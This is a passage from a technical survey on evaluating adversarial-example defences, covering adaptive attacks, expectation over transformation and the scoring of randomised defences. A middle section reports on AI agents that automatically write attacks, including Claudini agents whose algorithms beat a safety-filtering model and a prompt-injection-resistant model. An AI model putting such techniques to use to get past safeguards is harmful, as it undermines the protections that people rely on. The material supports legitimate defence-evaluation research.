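By 2020, most researchers who proposed defences were testing them with adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues examined whether those tests were good enough. They chose thirteen peer-reviewed defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Each defence had to illustrate an idea clearly, and if two shared an idea, they took only one. They report every defence they chose, so they did not leave out any that resisted attack. The thirteen are not a random sample, so the result does not give the share of all published defences that would fail.

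All thirteen defences failed to some degree, and most left the model no more robust than an undefended one. The researchers behind twelve of them replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues describe nearly all the original evaluations as adaptive, but by their own case notes four of the thirteen papers contained no analysis of adaptive attacks. The other evaluations fell short for various reasons. Some researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one. Others had built attacks with so many parts that they no longer worked properly. Four examples, all on CIFAR-10, show the range of mistakes:

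| Defence | Fault in the original evaluation | Accuracy before | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup Inference | Averaged adversarial examples from several known attacks, and ignored how the defence mixes images | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Tried to fool the detectors for every class, although only the one for the predicted class matters | 30% | 11% |
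| Error Correcting Codes | Computed gradients through numerically unstable steps | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Ran attacks for only 10 small steps | 48% | 0% |

Mixup Inference still has 43.9% accuracy, but nearly all of that robustness comes from its adversarially trained model, which has 42.5% accuracy without the defence.

Breaking Ensemble Diversity required no new kind of attack. Its designers had tested it with several attacks, but three of these were close variants of PGD, and each took 10 steps of ε/10. With these settings, an attack that starts at the original image reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and three repetitions reduced it to 7%. A different attack, published after the defence, succeeded on the remaining images.

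### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao's model in the AutoAttack table uses a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values (one in ten in the version Tramèr and colleagues tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, making the output jump. The defence's designers argued that these jumps would defeat gradient-based attacks, and they reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

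Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD but ran it for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss went up and down without reliably rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted how the logits changed as they moved an image in a random direction. Even over changes of less than 0.1% of the pixel range, the plot showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. A gradient describes only the stretch the image is on, so it gives no information about what lies beyond the next jump.

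They solved this by measuring the slope over a wider area. At each step of the attack, they evaluated the loss at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image and used the differences to estimate which direction raised the loss on average. The averaging smooths out the jumps. With adversarial training, 100 steps of PGD along these smoothed gradients reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%, and without it, from 13.1% to 0%. Adversarial training alone does much better than 0.16%, so the defence had removed most of the robustness that the training provided.

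AutoAttack's figure of 18.5% for Xiao's model was low enough to refute the original claim, but it still overstated the model's robustness, which was almost zero.

### The Odds are Odd

The second case is a detector, a defence that rejects suspicious inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. *The Odds are Odd*, the paper that introduced it, starts from the assumption that random noise affects adversarial examples more than ordinary images. The defence adds noise to the input many times and checks how far the predicted class's lead over each other class changes on average:

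change = (lead before noise) − (average lead after noise)

If the change exceeds a threshold for any class, the defence rejects the image. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They also tried an attack that averaged over the noise, which succeeded more often than the others but still rarely.

Tramèr and colleagues found that PGD and minimum-perturbation attacks both produce images whose scores change too much under noise. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that the model gives "dog" a lead of 5 on an ordinary picture of a dog, that noise reduces the lead to 4.5, and that the defence flags any change above 2. PGD pushes the loss as high as it can, so it may turn a cat into a "dog" with a lead of 40. Noise might reduce that to 25, and the defence would flag the change of 15. A minimum-perturbation attack stops as soon as the model's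 answer changes, so the lead may be only 0.1. A little noise turns the answer back to "cat", with a lead of −3 for "dog", and the change of 3.1 is also too large. Averaging over the noise makes PGD's examples more stable, but the model is still far too confident in them.

To escape detection, an adversarial example must have both a normal lead and a normal response to noise. The new attack therefore copies an ordinary image. The attacker takes a clean image x_t of another class, records its logits z(x_t), and searches within the budget for a changed image x′ that minimises

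‖ z(x′) − z(x_t) ‖²

Here ‖ · ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of logits. This attack fooled the classifier every time, but the detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten kinds. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this loss over the noise, the detector caught none. The original evaluation had averaged over the noise too, but with PGD's usual loss, so the improvement came from changing the loss.

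The same logit-matching idea worked against several other defences in the study. But Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as templates, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They recommend BPDA only as a last resort, since simpler methods often work and are easier to check.

### A one-line error in an evaluation

An adaptive evaluation can also fail because of a programming error. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence accepted at a leading computer security conference. The evaluation code wrongly applied BPDA to the defence's image transformation, so the attack followed a poor approximation of the gradient instead of the real one. Carlini changed the one line that applied BPDA, and accuracy fell to 0%.

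The defence's designers replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and added a component that rounded pixel values, which the paper did not mention. The evaluation of this version failed to use BPDA where it was needed, and Carlini broke the defence by adding it, again in one line of code. A third version changed about 300 lines, and he broke it by disabling one of them. The designers maintained that the missing components were not fundamental and that a conference paper had no room for them. Carlini answered that a paper should describe any component its defence depends on to withstand attack.

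Two results in the paper already showed that the evaluation was wrong:

- The defence kept over 60% accuracy on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. That is half the pixel range, enough to turn every image flat grey, so accuracy cannot exceed about 10%.
- In another test, accuracy was 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. Leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget, so accuracy under a competent attack can never be higher than clean accuracy. The designers explained that their defence removed noise from the images. But then an "attack" that did nothing would have been stronger than the ones they used.

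A reviewer could have made both checks from the figures alone, without running any code. Carlini found similar errors in a paper from the previous year's conference. That paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5, although a pixel can change by at most 1.

Error Correcting Codes included a similar curve, with nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. The paper cited the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that the defence was not masking gradients, but the drop was not nearly large enough. The warning sign for Ensemble Diversity was its suspiciously high accuracy of 30.4% at ε = 0.02, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model. The paper's main text did not comment on this.

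### Can the work be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. AutoAttack's designers had tested it on four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that the hand-written attacks broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors. These are good arguments against relying on a fixed suite of attacks, but they apply less well to a program that can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it, which language models have since made possible.

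Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark to measure how well AI agents, which are language models that can read files and run programs, can break defences. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and kept those they could get to run, which gave 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent receives a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It breaks the defence if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

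In the preprint, the agent had to complete four stages: run the defence on an image, make the defence differentiable, carry out a one-step attack and extend that attack to PGD. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real-world defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Most of the failures therefore came before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that it doesn't have. An agent's failure to break a defence may therefore be due more to the software than to the strength of the defence.

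For the published version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) also tested newer models and combined the results of several agents:

| Attacker | Real-world defences broken | Course defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because some defences are partly robust. Mądry's adversarially trained model keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would count as unbroken by this rule. The threshold can also be lenient, since an attack that reduces a defence's accuracy from 80% to 39% counts as a break even if a better attack would reduce it to zero. The figures are from mid-2025 and, given the steep rise between two models, probably understate what agents can do now.

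More recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published attack methods and a program to score new ones. The agents wrote, tested and revised attack algorithms without human help. Against a model that filters unsafe requests, their best algorithm succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. Another algorithm, developed on unrelated models, succeeded every time against a model trained to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). The best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time.

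Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning published methods, and the agents did much worse without the library. Tramèr and colleagues also needed only well-known techniques for their thirteen attacks. But the target language models in *Claudini* supplied usable gradients, so the agents did not have to repair a masked one, a step where agents often failed in *AutoAdvExBench*. The results are strong evidence that agents can improve an attack once a gradient path exists, and weaker evidence that they can find that path. *Claudini* proposes attacks by such agents as the minimum test for any new defence.

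*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that the best approach against image classifiers was for a person to write attack code and let it run, but that with language models, expert humans working by trial and error still routinely beat automated attacks. Automated tests have improved since then. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite prompt injections to suit the defence under test. Across ten defences and five target models, these injections often had much higher success rates than the fixed ones in standard benchmarks. Some defences held up, especially those that restrict what the surrounding system allows the model to do.

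## Attacking a randomised defence: random resizing and padding

A randomised defence draws new random values each time it classifies an image, so an adversarial example has to work for draws the defence has not made yet. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed a simple defence that randomly changes each image's size and position before classifying it. The defence came second in a 2017 competition, and two other groups broke it in early 2018.

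### How the defence works

The defence goes in front of an existing ImageNet classifier, such as Inception-v3, which reads images of 299 × 299 pixels. It has three steps:

1. Pick a whole number r at random from 299 to 330 and resize the image to r × r pixels.
2. Place the resized image at a random position in a frame of 331 × 331 pixels and fill the rest of the frame with zeros.
3. Classify the result with the original network.

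An image of size r fits into the frame at 332 − r positions in each direction. At size 299 there are 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions, and at size 330 there are 2 × 2 = 4. Summing over all the sizes gives 33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528 possible patterns.

Random resizing and padding require no retraining, take almost no time and only slightly reduce accuracy on clean images. On 5,000 images that all four test networks had classified correctly without the defence, Inception-v3 still got 97.3% right with it, and the other three got more than 98% right.

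Xie and colleagues expected the defence to work because iterative attacks transfer poorly. Over many small steps, such an attack fits its changes to the exact parameters of one network, and a slight resizing or shift may be enough to spoil the fit. A white-box attacker could include a fixed transformation in the attack, but not one that the defence has yet to choose. One-step attacks such as FGSM fit the network less closely and transfer better, so the group proposed combining the defence with an adversarially trained network to counter them.

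### Three tests with fixed patterns

To test the defence, the group computed adversarial examples on a model with fixed patterns, then fed them to the defended model, which chose its patterns at random. They considered three attackers:

- An attacker who doesn't know about the defence and attacks the original network.
- An attacker who knows about the defence and attacks it with one fixed pattern. The image keeps its original size and sits in the centre of the frame, with 16 zeros on each side.
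- An attacker who attacks 21 fixed patterns at once. They combine five sizes between 299 and 331 with five positions, the four corners and the centre. At size 331 the image fills the frame, so that size adds only one pattern. The defence itself never draws size 331.

Each attacker used FGSM with three budgets, as well as two iterative attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both are minimum-perturbation attacks that measure the change by L2 distance. The table shows the accuracy of Inception-v3 with the defence. The last column comes from only 500 images, because attacking 21 patterns takes much more computation.

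| Attack | Attacker unaware of the defence | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 5/255 | 54.5% | 53.9% | 34.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The iterative attacks had almost no effect in the first two tests, where accuracy was about the same as on unaltered images. Knowing about the defence didn't help an attacker who targeted only one pattern. With 21 patterns, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 62.9%, though an adversarially trained network with the same defence kept 86.1%. The group called the 21-pattern attack very strong and concluded that the defence was effective even against it.

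### Is the one-step result a warning sign?

In the 21-pattern test, FGSM reduced Inception-v3's accuracy the most, to 32.8%. Both iterative attacks were much less effective. A one-step attack outperforming an iterative one is among the warning signs of masked gradients described earlier.

But the sign assumes that both attacks have the same budget and the same aim, and here they differed in both. FGSM moved every pixel by the full 10/255. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner searched for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so they stopped just past the boundary between two labels. Suppose such an attack gives the wrong label a lead of 0.1 on the patterns it was computed for, and a new pattern moves the lead up or down by 1. The correct label will then win on many of the new patterns. An attack that used its whole budget might give the wrong label a lead of 4, and a new pattern wouldn't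 change the result. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for how far past the boundary to go, but the paper doesn't give the value used.

Another of the group's experiments suggests that the examples were fragile. They enlarged the images to 330 × 330 pixels, which leaves only four positions in the frame, each one pixel away from its neighbours. The attacker used three positions and the defence used the fourth. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded almost every time on its own three positions, but accuracy on the fourth was 70.2% under this attack and 97.2% under DeepFool. The group took this as evidence that changing the padding works well as a defence, but if moving an image by one pixel undoes an attack, the attack may have stopped too early.

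So the 32.8% shows that the tests lacked an obvious attack (an iterative one that uses the whole budget, such as PGD), but not that the defence masks gradients.

The 21-pattern test was also flawed because the Carlini–Wagner attack overfitted to those patterns, a problem that a larger budget alone would not fix. The attack cut accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns, but accuracy was 62.9% on randomly drawn ones. FGSM hardly overfitted, with accuracy of 30.4% on the 21 patterns and 32.8% on random ones, but its single step was too weak to fool the network more often. A better attack would have to take many steps without overfitting to a short list of patterns.

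### Expectation over transformation

Xie and colleagues recognised that the strongest attack would take all 12,528 patterns into account. They called this "computationally impossible", because making so many patterns fail together would take an extremely long time and "may not even converge". They were right that the full calculation takes a lot of computation, since an attack that computed the gradient for every pattern at each of 100 steps would need more than 1.25 million gradients per image.

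Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids this cost by sampling. Let t be a random pattern, f the network and x′ the altered image. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over all patterns,

E_t[ L(f(t(x′)), y) ]

where E_t is the average over the defence's random choices. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and an average is a sum divided by a constant, so

∇ E_t[ L(f(t(x′)), y) ] = E_t[ ∇ L(f(t(x′)), y) ]

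The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients for the individual patterns, so the attacker can estimate it from a sample. If the attacker draws k patterns and averages their gradients, the estimate is correct on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The error also depends on how much the gradients differ between patterns, but not on how many patterns there are. If the gradients varied by the same amount, a defence with a million patterns would be no harder to sample than one with 12,528.

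Each step of the attack then runs as follows:

1. Draw k patterns in the same way as the defence does.
2. Apply each pattern to the current image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels. Resizing and padding are both differentiable, so this needs no substitute gradient.
3. Average the k gradients.
4. Take a PGD step along the average, and project the image back into the budget.

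The attack draws new patterns at each step. With k = 10 patterns per step and 100 steps, it computes 1,000 gradients over up to 1,000 different patterns, so it is unlikely to overfit to any of them. The attacker has to draw from the same patterns as the defence, with the same probabilities. For example, if all 32 sizes are equally likely, each of the four patterns at size 330 comes up about 270 times as often as each pattern at size 299.

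A toy example shows the difference between fitting one pattern and fitting the average. Suppose an image has two pixels and the defence has two equally likely patterns, A and B. The gradient of the loss is (3, 1) under A and (−1, 1) under B, so the mean gradient is (1, 1). The attacker may move each pixel by ε, and the loss is linear over that range.

| Step | Change in loss under A | Change in loss under B | Average change |
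|---|---|---|---|
| (−ε, +ε), fitted to B | −2ε | +2ε | 0 |
| (+ε, +ε), fitted to the mean | +4ε | 0 | +2ε |

A step fitted to pattern B raises the loss by 2ε on B, but on average over the defence's random draws it doesn't raise the loss at all. An attacker who looks only at B might therefore think that the attack is working. A step fitted to the mean gradient raises the average loss by 2ε.

The same example shows why it helps to average several draws before taking the sign. With one draw per step, half the steps move the first pixel up and half move it down, so the moves cancel on average. With ten draws, the averaged gradient has the right sign for the first pixel whenever at least three of the ten are A, which happens about 95% of the time. EOT raises the average loss, but not necessarily the loss under every pattern. Here, the better step does not raise the loss under B at all, so the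 attacker still has to check on new draws under how many patterns the finished example fools the model.

### Where the method came from

EOT was already available when Xie's group tested their defence. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) had developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make adversarial examples that keep working in the physical world, where camera angle, distance and lighting change between photographs. Their best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, Inception-v3 labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle only twice.

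They also attacked 1,000 flat images, each with a randomly chosen target label. The random transformations included rotation, noise, changes of brightness, and the two operations that the resizing-and-padding defence uses, rescaling and shifting. On average, an altered image received the target label under 96.4% of random transformations. They limited the changes by a different measure of distance, so the experiment doesn't give a robust accuracy for the defence. But it shows that attackers could already make examples that withstand random rescaling and shifting.

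Sangxia Huang's attack, a leading entry in the 2017 competition, used the same idea. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Huang averaged gradients over a few random distortions of each image so that the adversarial examples would transfer better to unknown models. The distortions severely reduced the success of his targeted attacks, so he used them only in attacks where any wrong label would do.

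### The refutation

Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to the resizing-and-padding defence with Inception-v3 and 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. They used a budget of ε = 0.031 (8/255), smaller than the 10/255 used for the 32.8% result. They also made the task harder by requiring the attack to produce a randomly chosen target label and counting it as successful only if the defence misclassified the image on all 10 random draws. Accuracy still fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, and the attack produced its target label for every image. They concluded that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns.

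Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached almost the same result independently, with a budget of only 2/255. The 21-pattern attack left 36% accuracy. When they instead drew one new random pattern for each gradient step, accuracy fell to 1%. Each step of this stronger attack needed one gradient instead of 21. One draw per step was enough because they generally used the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient steps. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, so it averages over successive draws in much the same way as taking several at once.

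An attacker doesn't need to compute all the patterns, because an example that fools enough randomly drawn ones will usually fool the others too. These results therefore answer the argument that attacking all the patterns is impossible.

The method also works when the randomness is inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of the values in each layer to zero and is more likely to keep the large ones. Dhillon and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018, had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, and had to fix a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with ε = 0.031. Accuracy was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if it worked on ten draws out of ten. Tramèr and colleagues later concluded that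 defences rarely benefit from randomness unless there is a principled reason for including it.

### When the gradients are noisier

Resizing and padding change an image only slightly, so an attack needs few draws to estimate the average gradient. Other defences vary more from draw to draw, and using too few draws can make them look much stronger than they are. In tests of one randomised defence, *DRIFT* (2025) found that going from 5 to 20 draws per step lowered accuracy by about 6 points at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy fell by 6.3 points between 10 and 20 draws and had not levelled off, so even the 20-draw figure may be too high. Testers should keep increasing the number of draws, as with the number of steps, until accuracy stops falling.

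More draws may not be enough. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, examined defences that apply a long series of random changes to each image, such as noise, blurring, colour shifts and rotation. They tuned one to be as robust as possible and tested it on ten ImageNet classes with a budget of 16/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
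|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% |
| Their own attack | 6.3% |

Their attack still averages over random draws but differs from standard EOT in three main ways. It averages the logits of the transformed copies, rather than their losses, and then computes a loss equal to the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. It gives more weight to gradients that take the most direct route through the network. It also uses momentum, which carries part of each step into the next to even out the noise. Accuracy fell only to 23% with momentum but the old loss, and to 51% with the other changes but no momentum. Even the full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off.

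AutoAttack did badly because its attacks usually stop as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. With a randomised defence, that answer may be due to a lucky draw, and the same example may fail on the next draw. This problem also affected the minimum-perturbation attacks on resizing and padding.

Randomness can still make attacks harder. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) attacked several defences on 100 ImageNet images, using EOT, BPDA or both as needed. The attacks succeeded against all the defences, but they needed larger changes to fool the randomised ones, which included cropping and rescaling. Similarly, examples in the turtle experiments generally needed larger changes to withstand a wider range of transformations. A randomised defence might therefore keep some robustness at a small enough budget, but a budget of 2/255 was enough to defeat resizing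 and padding with an ordinary network.

Some of the remaining robustness may be real. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EOT as a kind of transfer attack, because the attacker optimises for the average over all draws but faces one particular draw. Averaged gradients were only slightly closer to the true gradient for that draw than gradients computed for a different draw. A white-box attacker is not allowed to know the draw, so the resulting weakness of the attack counts in the defence's favour. It is an evaluation error only if a better attack on the average would have succeeded, as with the 70.8% above.

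### The competition entry was a different model

The model that came second in 2017 was not the one that these attacks broke. Xie and colleagues changed four things for the competition:

- They replaced Inception-v3 with a larger network that had undergone ensemble adversarial training.
- They narrowed the range of sizes to 310–330, which leaves 3,794 patterns.
- They flipped the image left to right with probability 0.5 for each pattern, which doubles that number.
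- They averaged the network's predictions over 30 random patterns for each image.

Neither refutation gives an accuracy for this combination. Uesato and colleagues tested each idea separately because they wanted to show that the original evaluations had missed adversarial examples. The 0% and 1% figures therefore refute the claim that random resizing and padding protects an ordinary network from white-box attacks, but they don't measure the competition entry's accuracy.

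The entry would probably also have done badly against a white-box attacker. Without the randomisation, its adversarially trained network kept only 0.9% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack in the group's own tests. Both main parts of the entry therefore fail when attacked separately, and Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work which found that combined defences are usually not much stronger than their strongest part. Averaging 30 predictions also makes the model's output less random. This protects against images that fool the model under only a few resizing and padding patterns, but it gives the attacker a steadier target, close to the average that EOT already attacks.

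The group's high scores for the adversarially trained network are weak evidence against this. With the randomisation, it kept 87.9% accuracy under 21-pattern FGSM at ε = 10/255, but FGSM is a poor test of this network. Without the randomisation, its accuracy under FGSM rose from 84.4% to 90.2% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 10/255, which is another warning sign of masked gradients.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried a similar combination by adding adversarial training to their own randomised defence. On the ImageNet classes, accuracy under their attack rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%. On CIFAR-10, it rose more, from 29.9% to 41.3%, but remained below the 45.3% of an adversarially trained network without any randomness. They suspected their training attack, at 50 steps, was too weak for a defence that takes over 1,000 steps to break. The competition entry may also have kept some robustness through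 adversarial training, but its high rank is weak evidence of this, because the competing attackers did not know that it used random resizing and padding.

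## Measuring a defence whose answers vary

A randomised defence may classify the same adversarial example correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. RobustBench avoids this problem by excluding such models. Anyone who tests them must decide how many times to run the defence on each image, what share of wrong answers counts as a successful attack, and how many tries the attacker gets. These decisions alone can move the reported accuracy from near zero to near 100%.

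### Rules for counting a success

Suppose the tester runs the defence ten times on each finished adversarial example. The tester could count the attack as successful if the first answer is wrong, if any of the ten is wrong, if more than half are wrong, or only if all ten are wrong. The table shows the measured accuracy under each rule, assuming that the answers are independent and that every image has the same chance of a wrong answer.

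| Chance that one draw is wrong | First answer | Any of 10 wrong | Majority wrong | All 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 35% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 62% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 20% | under 0.01% | 3% | 89% |

In the last row, the defence gives the wrong answer four times out of five, but its accuracy under the all-wrong rule is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The rule is reasonable for an evaluator who wants to refute a claim, because it makes the attacker's task harder. Athalye and colleagues required ten wrong answers out of ten against resizing and padding, and accuracy still fell to 0%. If the designers of a defence use the same rule, it overstates the defence's accuracy.

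The any-wrong rule has the opposite bias, especially if the tester applies it during the attack and stops at the first error. An attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step makes 1,000 draws. An image that the defence misclassifies once in a thousand runs has a 63% chance of being misclassified at least once, even if the attack does nothing. Testers can avoid this by saving the finished examples and counting errors on fresh draws. They should also measure clean accuracy under the same rule, since the defence sometimes misclassifies unaltered images too.

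The majority rule suits a defence that takes a vote over several draws. If the real system classifies each image only once, the majority rule measures a different defence, which needs more computation.

### Repeated tries

An average over single draws can hide large differences between images. Suppose one defence always fails on 10% of the adversarial examples and never on the rest, while another fails on each example 10% of the time. Both have 90% accuracy on a single draw. If the attacker may submit each example 20 times, the first defence still has 90% accuracy. The second fails at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, so its accuracy falls to about 12%. A report on a randomised defence should therefore include the failure rate for each image as well as the average.

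Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a defence classifies an example correctly with probability p on each try, it classifies it correctly on all N tries with probability pᴺ. A version that uses the same random values every time has the same expected accuracy on the first try, but its answer to a given input never changes, so repeating the input doesn't help the attacker.

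One test on CIFAR-10 used randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The classifier labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, and the labels were then divided into groups to count how often a group's vote was wrong. As the number of tries grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed version, even when each vote used 100 copies.

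How many tries to allow an attacker depends on where the defence will run. A login system can block a user after ten failures, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that someone sending spam or phishing messages can usually try as often as they like. Fixing the random values stops attackers who resubmit the same input, but those who change the image slightly between tries can still get different answers.

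The second part of the argument is that randomness makes a defence harder to evaluate without making it more robust. Lucas and colleagues compared three defences with versions that reused the same noise, attacking both with PGD. For randomised smoothing, the two versions had the same robust accuracy once each vote included about five noisy copies of the input. For a defence that uses an energy-based model (a network that scores how natural an image looks), the two versions had nearly identical robust accuracy.

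The third defence, DiffPure, removes noise from images with a diffusion model. Its accuracy was 67% with a single noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with either three patterns or fresh noise each time. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness came from the noise removal. But a white-box attacker could average over three known patterns, so it would be surprising if three patterns added 21 points of real robustness over one. More likely, the changing noise disrupted an attack that wasn't designed for it, and the 88% was too high. Later tests of DiffPure, described below, support this explanation.

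### Evaluating the averaged classifier

Instead of choosing a rule for varying answers, an evaluator can define the defence so that its answer does not vary. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, propose evaluating

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

where T is the random transformation, f gives the classifier's logits and E is the average over all draws. F always gives the same answer for the same image, and it is also the function that expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the average over H draws comes as close as desired when H is large enough.

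Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5 on average, but the lead varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2. If the leads follow a normal distribution, one draw is wrong 40% of the time, an average of 10 draws 21% of the time, and an average of 150 draws 0.1% of the time. F classifies this image correctly, but a tester who used 10 draws might wrongly report an adversarial example. Hill and colleagues found many such images in their own tests, whose labels changed with about 10 draws but stayed correct with about 150. Earlier evaluations had typically used one draw, or between 10 and 30.

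Their defence changes each image in 1,500 small random steps, guided by an energy-based model, before an ordinary classifier labels it. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 84.1% on clean images and 54.9% under a combined EOT and BPDA attack with a budget of 8/255. With 100 steps or fewer, it had almost no robustness. The 54.9% may be too high, because BPDA treated the whole purification as the identity function, which has since proved a weak way to attack elaborate purifiers.

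Testing the averaged classifier makes sense only if users get something close to it. With 150 draws of 1,500 steps each, a single answer takes 225,000 updates to the image. A system that uses one draw to save time will be less accurate on borderline images than the evaluation suggests.

The tester must also state whether the defence averages probabilities or takes a majority vote across draws. If three draws give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and "dog" is the only alternative, the average favours "cat" but a majority vote favours "dog". Sitawarin and colleagues averaged probabilities because this worked better in their tests than the more common majority vote.

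### The Barrage of Random Transforms

A good counting rule doesn't help if the attack is weak. In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies randomly chosen image transformations in random order. They reported robust accuracy 24 times as high as that of earlier defences. Some of the transformations have no useful gradient, so Raff's group trained small networks to imitate the transformations and used those networks in the backward pass, a form of BPDA.

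Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence, since the official code and trained model were not public, and attacked it on ten ImageNet classes. Every attack used EOT, 40 steps and a budget of 16/255. Only the way of computing gradients differed:

| Gradient | Accuracy, nearly full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
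| Identity function for all | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The attack worked less well with the imitation networks than when it treated the transformations as if they did nothing. Each output pixel of such a network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network can't imitate cropping, which may move pixels much further. The networks had also learned from unaltered images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already changed.

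The accuracies are averages over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals of at most 0.3 points either way. These intervals include the uncertainty from the defence's random choices but not from the choice of test images.

### How much randomness, and at what price

Many defences are not random enough to need EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, compared attacks with the same total number of gradient computations. Against a defence that rotates each image by up to 90 degrees either way, 10 steps with five random draws each and 50 steps with one draw each both fooled the model on all 1,000 ImageNet images. They then repeated published attacks on other defences without EOT, relying on many small steps to average over the randomness. This attack completely broke the resizing and padding defence in 200 steps with one draw each,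 while the version with EOT used 30,000 gradient computations.

EOT was still slightly better in some cases, and Gao and colleagues do not suggest giving it up. Against the detector from *The Odds are Odd*, the attack succeeded on every image with EOT and on 96.1% of images without it, using 4,000 gradients in both cases.

A designer who responds by adding more randomness usually also trains the classifier on transformed images, because it would otherwise make more mistakes on them. This training makes the classifier more invariant, meaning that it is more likely to give the same answer whichever random transformation is applied. A completely invariant classifier gives the same answers as it would without the defence, so it is just as vulnerable.

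Gao and colleagues work this out for a classifier that reads a single number. The number comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for one class and on −1 for the other, and the classifier answers according to its sign. The defence adds a random number from a normal distribution centred on 1. With a standard deviation of 1 for the added number and a perturbation budget of 0.5, their formulas give these results:

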